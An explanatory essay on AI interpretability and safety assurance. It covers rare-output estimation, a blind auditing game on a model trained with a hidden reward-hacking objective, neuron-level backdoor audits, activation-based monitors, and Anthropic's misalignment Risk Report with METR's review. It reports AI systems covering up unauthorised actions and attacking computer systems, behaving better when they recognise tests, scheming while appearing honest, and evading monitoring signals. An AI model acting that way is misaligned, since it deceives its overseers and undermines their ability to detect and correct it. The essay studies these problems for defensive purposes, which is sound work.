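Estimating how often a behaviour happens, even when it is too rare to appear in tests, is a more modest aim than showing that it never happens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC, studied this in small transformers. They tried to estimate how often a model would give its highest score to a particular token when run on random texts from a known distribution. They chose tokens with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and ran the models about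 four billion times to get reference answers. The methods they compared could use only about 65,000 runs, which would usually not produce the token at all.

One method, importance sampling, looks for inputs that lead to the rare output and then corrects for having looked. Let $P(x)$ be the normal probability of input $x$, and $Q(x)$ its probability under a new distribution that favours promising inputs. After $N$ runs on inputs drawn from $Q$, the estimate is

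$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, I(x_i)$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the rare output appeared and 0 if it didn't. If the search made an input a thousand times more likely than normal, a rare output on that input counts as only a thousandth of one.

The other method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an example of the rare output. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a smooth distribution to the model's internal values or scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output. For example, suppose a token's score is on average 10 points below the highest score, and the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The token gets the highest score only when the gap is five standard deviations smaller than average, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs.

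Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling is hard to use for ruling a problem out, because it depends on finding inputs that cause the problem. If the search misses the trigger, the estimate comes out too low. Extrapolation avoids the search but assumes that extreme cases follow the same pattern as ordinary ones. A separate mechanism that stays inactive on ordinary inputs would break that assumption. ARC's surprise accounting is meant to reveal this kind of missing structure, but nobody can yet apply it to a large model.

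The experiments also used an event that a computer can check exactly, namely whether a model chose a certain token, but it is often unclear whether a model deceived someone. A probability also depends on the distribution of inputs, which nobody can write down for a chatbot's future users.

Wu and Hilton suggest also using such estimates in training. Adversarial training finds inputs on which a model fails and trains the model not to fail on them, so it corrects only failures that someone has found. With a good estimate of the probability of failure, developers could train the model to lower that estimate even without an example of a failure. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

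### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a blind auditing game that tested how well today's partial tools find a problem known to exist. Sam Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had other researchers try to discover it.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

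Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used several techniques, including SAEs, searches of the training data and unusual prompts that drew revealing answers from the model. Amodei describes the exercise as practice for finding real flaws and says that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

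This is good evidence that people can find a hidden problem while most of the model remains unexplained. It is weaker evidence about how much the interpretability tools helped, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the flaws. Later work partly separates the effect of the tools from that of the data. In an automated version of such an audit, AI agents with the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the training data.

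If fine-tuning introduced a problem, auditors can also examine less of the model by concentrating on what changed. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used this comparison to find the neurons behind several kinds of behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models, including backdoors, and to build audits that detect the behaviour from the weights. The comparison wouldn't reveal a problem that both versions share.

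In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. Most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons help to show how. A partial explanation was enough here to refute a claim that the knowledge was gone. It would take a fuller explanation to confirm such a claim, because the knowledge might survive in a form that the neurons don't reveal.

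### What a clean result would be worth

The teams in the auditing game knew that something was wrong with the model, but an auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether anything is wrong and has to decide when to stop looking.

Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup that would very probably find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to treat whatever they found, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI scans. This is a less demanding goal than Olah's complete list. Doctors rely on scans that sometimes miss tumours, as long as they know roughly how often they do.

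Suppose 10 percent of models had a serious hidden problem, and the scan caught 90 percent of these problems without raising false alarms. The chance that a model with a clean scan still had a problem would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

If the scan caught only half the problems, the chance would be 5.3 percent. A clean scan is useful in both cases, but developers need to know which figure applies before they can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

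Auditing games are one way to estimate how often a scan of a model misses a problem. Doctors can learn how often a medical scan misses disease from patients who turn out to have been ill, but researchers have few confirmed cases of models that developed hidden goals in ordinary training, so they mostly have to plant the problems themselves. A planted objective may be easier to find than a natural one because researchers added it in a short burst of training on unusual documents. Four attempts, three of them successful, are too few to give a reliable rate even for planted problems.

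In April 2025, Amodei wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet that within five to ten years it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Amodei also worried that extremely capable AI might arrive before interpretability reached that point, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. On this view, interpretability can be worthwhile without being complete, because each advance lets developers find more problems. But detecting most problems is a much weaker standard than showing that a model has none, and the problems that remain might also be the hardest to detect by other methods.

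### The case for working on specific tasks

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses problems that seem important for making very capable AI go well, and judges its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems they expect later. Nanda and colleagues say partial understanding is enough for useful work. Their main example is the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which worked even though nobody understood much of the model's internals.

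Part of their argument comes from their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they tried to reduce the error in the SAEs' reconstructions. Eliminating it would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and they couldn't tell what a partial reduction would make possible. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team learned little in the first half of that year. They learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs did worse than simple probes. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

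Nanda and colleagues also doubt that complete reverse engineering is within reach. They cite superposition, self-repair, the persistent error in SAEs and the cost of models trained to be interpretable. Models have also become harder to study because they now work as agents that use tools over many steps, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated. Nanda and colleagues think very capable AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they especially value research that produces useful results in that time. They don't say that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks, but they do say that such work should also have to be shown to help on tasks.

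A common objection to task scores is that researchers will work on whatever raises a narrow score instead of on understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that this can happen. A lie detector that reacted only when a model openly planned to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss serious deception. They recommend regularly checking whether a task still tracks the real goal and testing on different data.

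They also argue that a task can test understanding. In the auditing game, for example, the teams had to work out what was going on inside a model. Another such task is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively, and then make the change. Someone who had only found a correlation would often fail such a test.

This answers much of the objection, but it works better for some claims than others, because a task needs a known answer or a prediction that someone can check. Researchers can score an auditor's search for a goal they planted, but when an auditor reports that an ordinary model has no hidden goal, nobody can mark the report right or wrong. Tasks can show how well a method finds certain kinds of problems, and people then have to judge how far those results apply to ordinary models.

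### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, defends the original goal with two arguments. The first is that full understanding can distinguish between hypotheses that behavioural tests can't. For example, an honest model and a scheming one, which only pretends to be honest until it has a better opportunity, may give the same answers in every test.

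Gao compares this to two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, run the program and guess what went wrong, but each run reveals very little. A debugger shows the program's whole state as it runs, and programmers who use one often discover at once that several of their assumptions were false.

In a 2023 essay, Olah makes a related point about looking only for what one expects to find. A probe trained to find dog heads in an image classifier can succeed on a layer that has no dog-head detector, because separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes give it enough information. Someone might then wrongly conclude that this layer detects dog heads, when the actual detector might come one layer later. Similarly, a probe for deception could succeed by combining features that usually accompany deception, and fail when they don't.

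Gao's second argument is that understanding stays useful for longer. Future systems will probably be very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works can tell whether it should still work, or at least get some warning before it fails. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who changes settings at random until broken software works again. Olah gives an example from physics of what a more detailed theory can add. The ideal gas law works well until the gas turns into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen requires a more detailed theory.

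This is a strong reason to explain the mechanism behind a particular safety method, but a weaker reason to explain everything in the model. An engineer can know why a steering vector works, and when it will stop working, without knowing how the model stores unrelated facts. Detailed knowledge of one model also may not carry over to the next, since that depends on how many features and circuits the two share.

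Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without defining it precisely. Every method still scores zero on the strictest tests, but researchers can move to stricter tests as their methods improve. A result on a harder test may look no more impressive than an older result on an easier one, so few people want to publish it. Gao proposes that the field reward rigour more. A fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to do the same for GPT-2.

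### Whether a person could hold the explanation

One commenter under Gao's essay doubts that anyone could reach the goal, and considers three versions of it:

- A person could answer any question about the model. The commenter thinks this is impossible, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of the detail, and no person could hold all of it.
- A person could answer any one question, given enough time to look things up. To be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, and that again requires all the detail.
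- A person could give a strong argument that falls short of certainty. The commenter thinks even this is difficult in practice, and sees no reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The second version fails because it requires certainty about the whole model. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer takes less, because a researcher can test a proposed cause by changing it. Determining whether a model could ever do a certain thing does require that certainty. The commenter's argument is therefore mostly about ruling things out, which is also where Gao's goal would be most valuable if anyone achieved it.

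The third version may still deserve to be called ambitious. Two fallible arguments can differ greatly in how much of the model they cover, just as a scan that misses 1 percent of problems is much better than one that misses half. The commenter also likes most of the research that Gao describes and thinks it may carry over better to future systems, so their disagreement may be more about what researchers should promise than about what work they should do.

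A mathematician who commented on the essay asks whether explanations might hold only for certain kinds of input. Researchers could perhaps cover all the relevant inputs with many such explanations. No one person would have to remember all of them, since different people could understand different ones. But someone would have to show that the explanations left no gaps, and it isn't obvious how to do that for inputs nobody has imagined.

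Another commenter argues that simpler methods can only help up to a point. They find a signal of misbehaviour, which developers then use to improve the model. The more developers use the signal this way, the less they can trust it, because a model may learn to avoid the signal rather than the misbehaviour. Someone who understood what had gone wrong could correct the cause. The commenter thinks ambitious work might also stay more reliable when used this way, but doesn't claim to know that it would.

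### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, but now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at several levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, but translating activations into text is going better.

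One of several reasons Lindsey gives for the urgency is that people may be losing an easier way to monitor models. Developers often check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

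Developers also need to explain real misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the act. A partial explanation suits this work well because investigators already know which act they need to explain.

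Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. The monitors inspect a model's internal activity for problems that its output might not show. According to Lindsey's team, the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such translations sometimes include false details, which is one reason for caution. A monitor also has to check huge numbers of harmless conversations. If one conversation in a million involved serious misbehaviour, a monitor that caught every such case but wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real problem. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss some real cases.

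A monitor with these faults can still be useful alongside other safeguards, especially if it catches problems they miss. How much it adds is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new, that their effectiveness is poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

The decisions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic show what the two teams expect to be useful soon, but not whether a complete explanation is possible or whether developers will eventually need one.

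### Can anyone rule out misalignment today?

Developers already have to argue that their models are safe without a complete explanation of any of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that its developers don't want. One of its central claims is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support this:

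| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely to have produced it |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four pieces of evidence would be enough alone, but together they can support a stronger conclusion, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. If each independently reduced the odds of misalignment by a factor of four, together they would reduce them by a factor of 256. But if models often recognise tests and behave better in them, as Sonnet 4.5 seemed to, that could weaken the evidence from both the current assessment and earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it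 believes.

For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic claims instead that the expected harm is low, and concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The concession is reasonable, because a tendency that shows up on one input in a million is much harder to rule out than one that affects most of what a model does. The rest of the case relies partly on safeguards that should limit the damage even if a model is misaligned.

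METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

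Some of the evidence against Anthropic's case came from examples that are not in the public version of its report. Because of these examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a heading that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

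Those two judgements are consistent. A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals are, so developers can reach that conclusion without explaining its internals. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and the case for safety then has to rest more on what developers know about the model's goals. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
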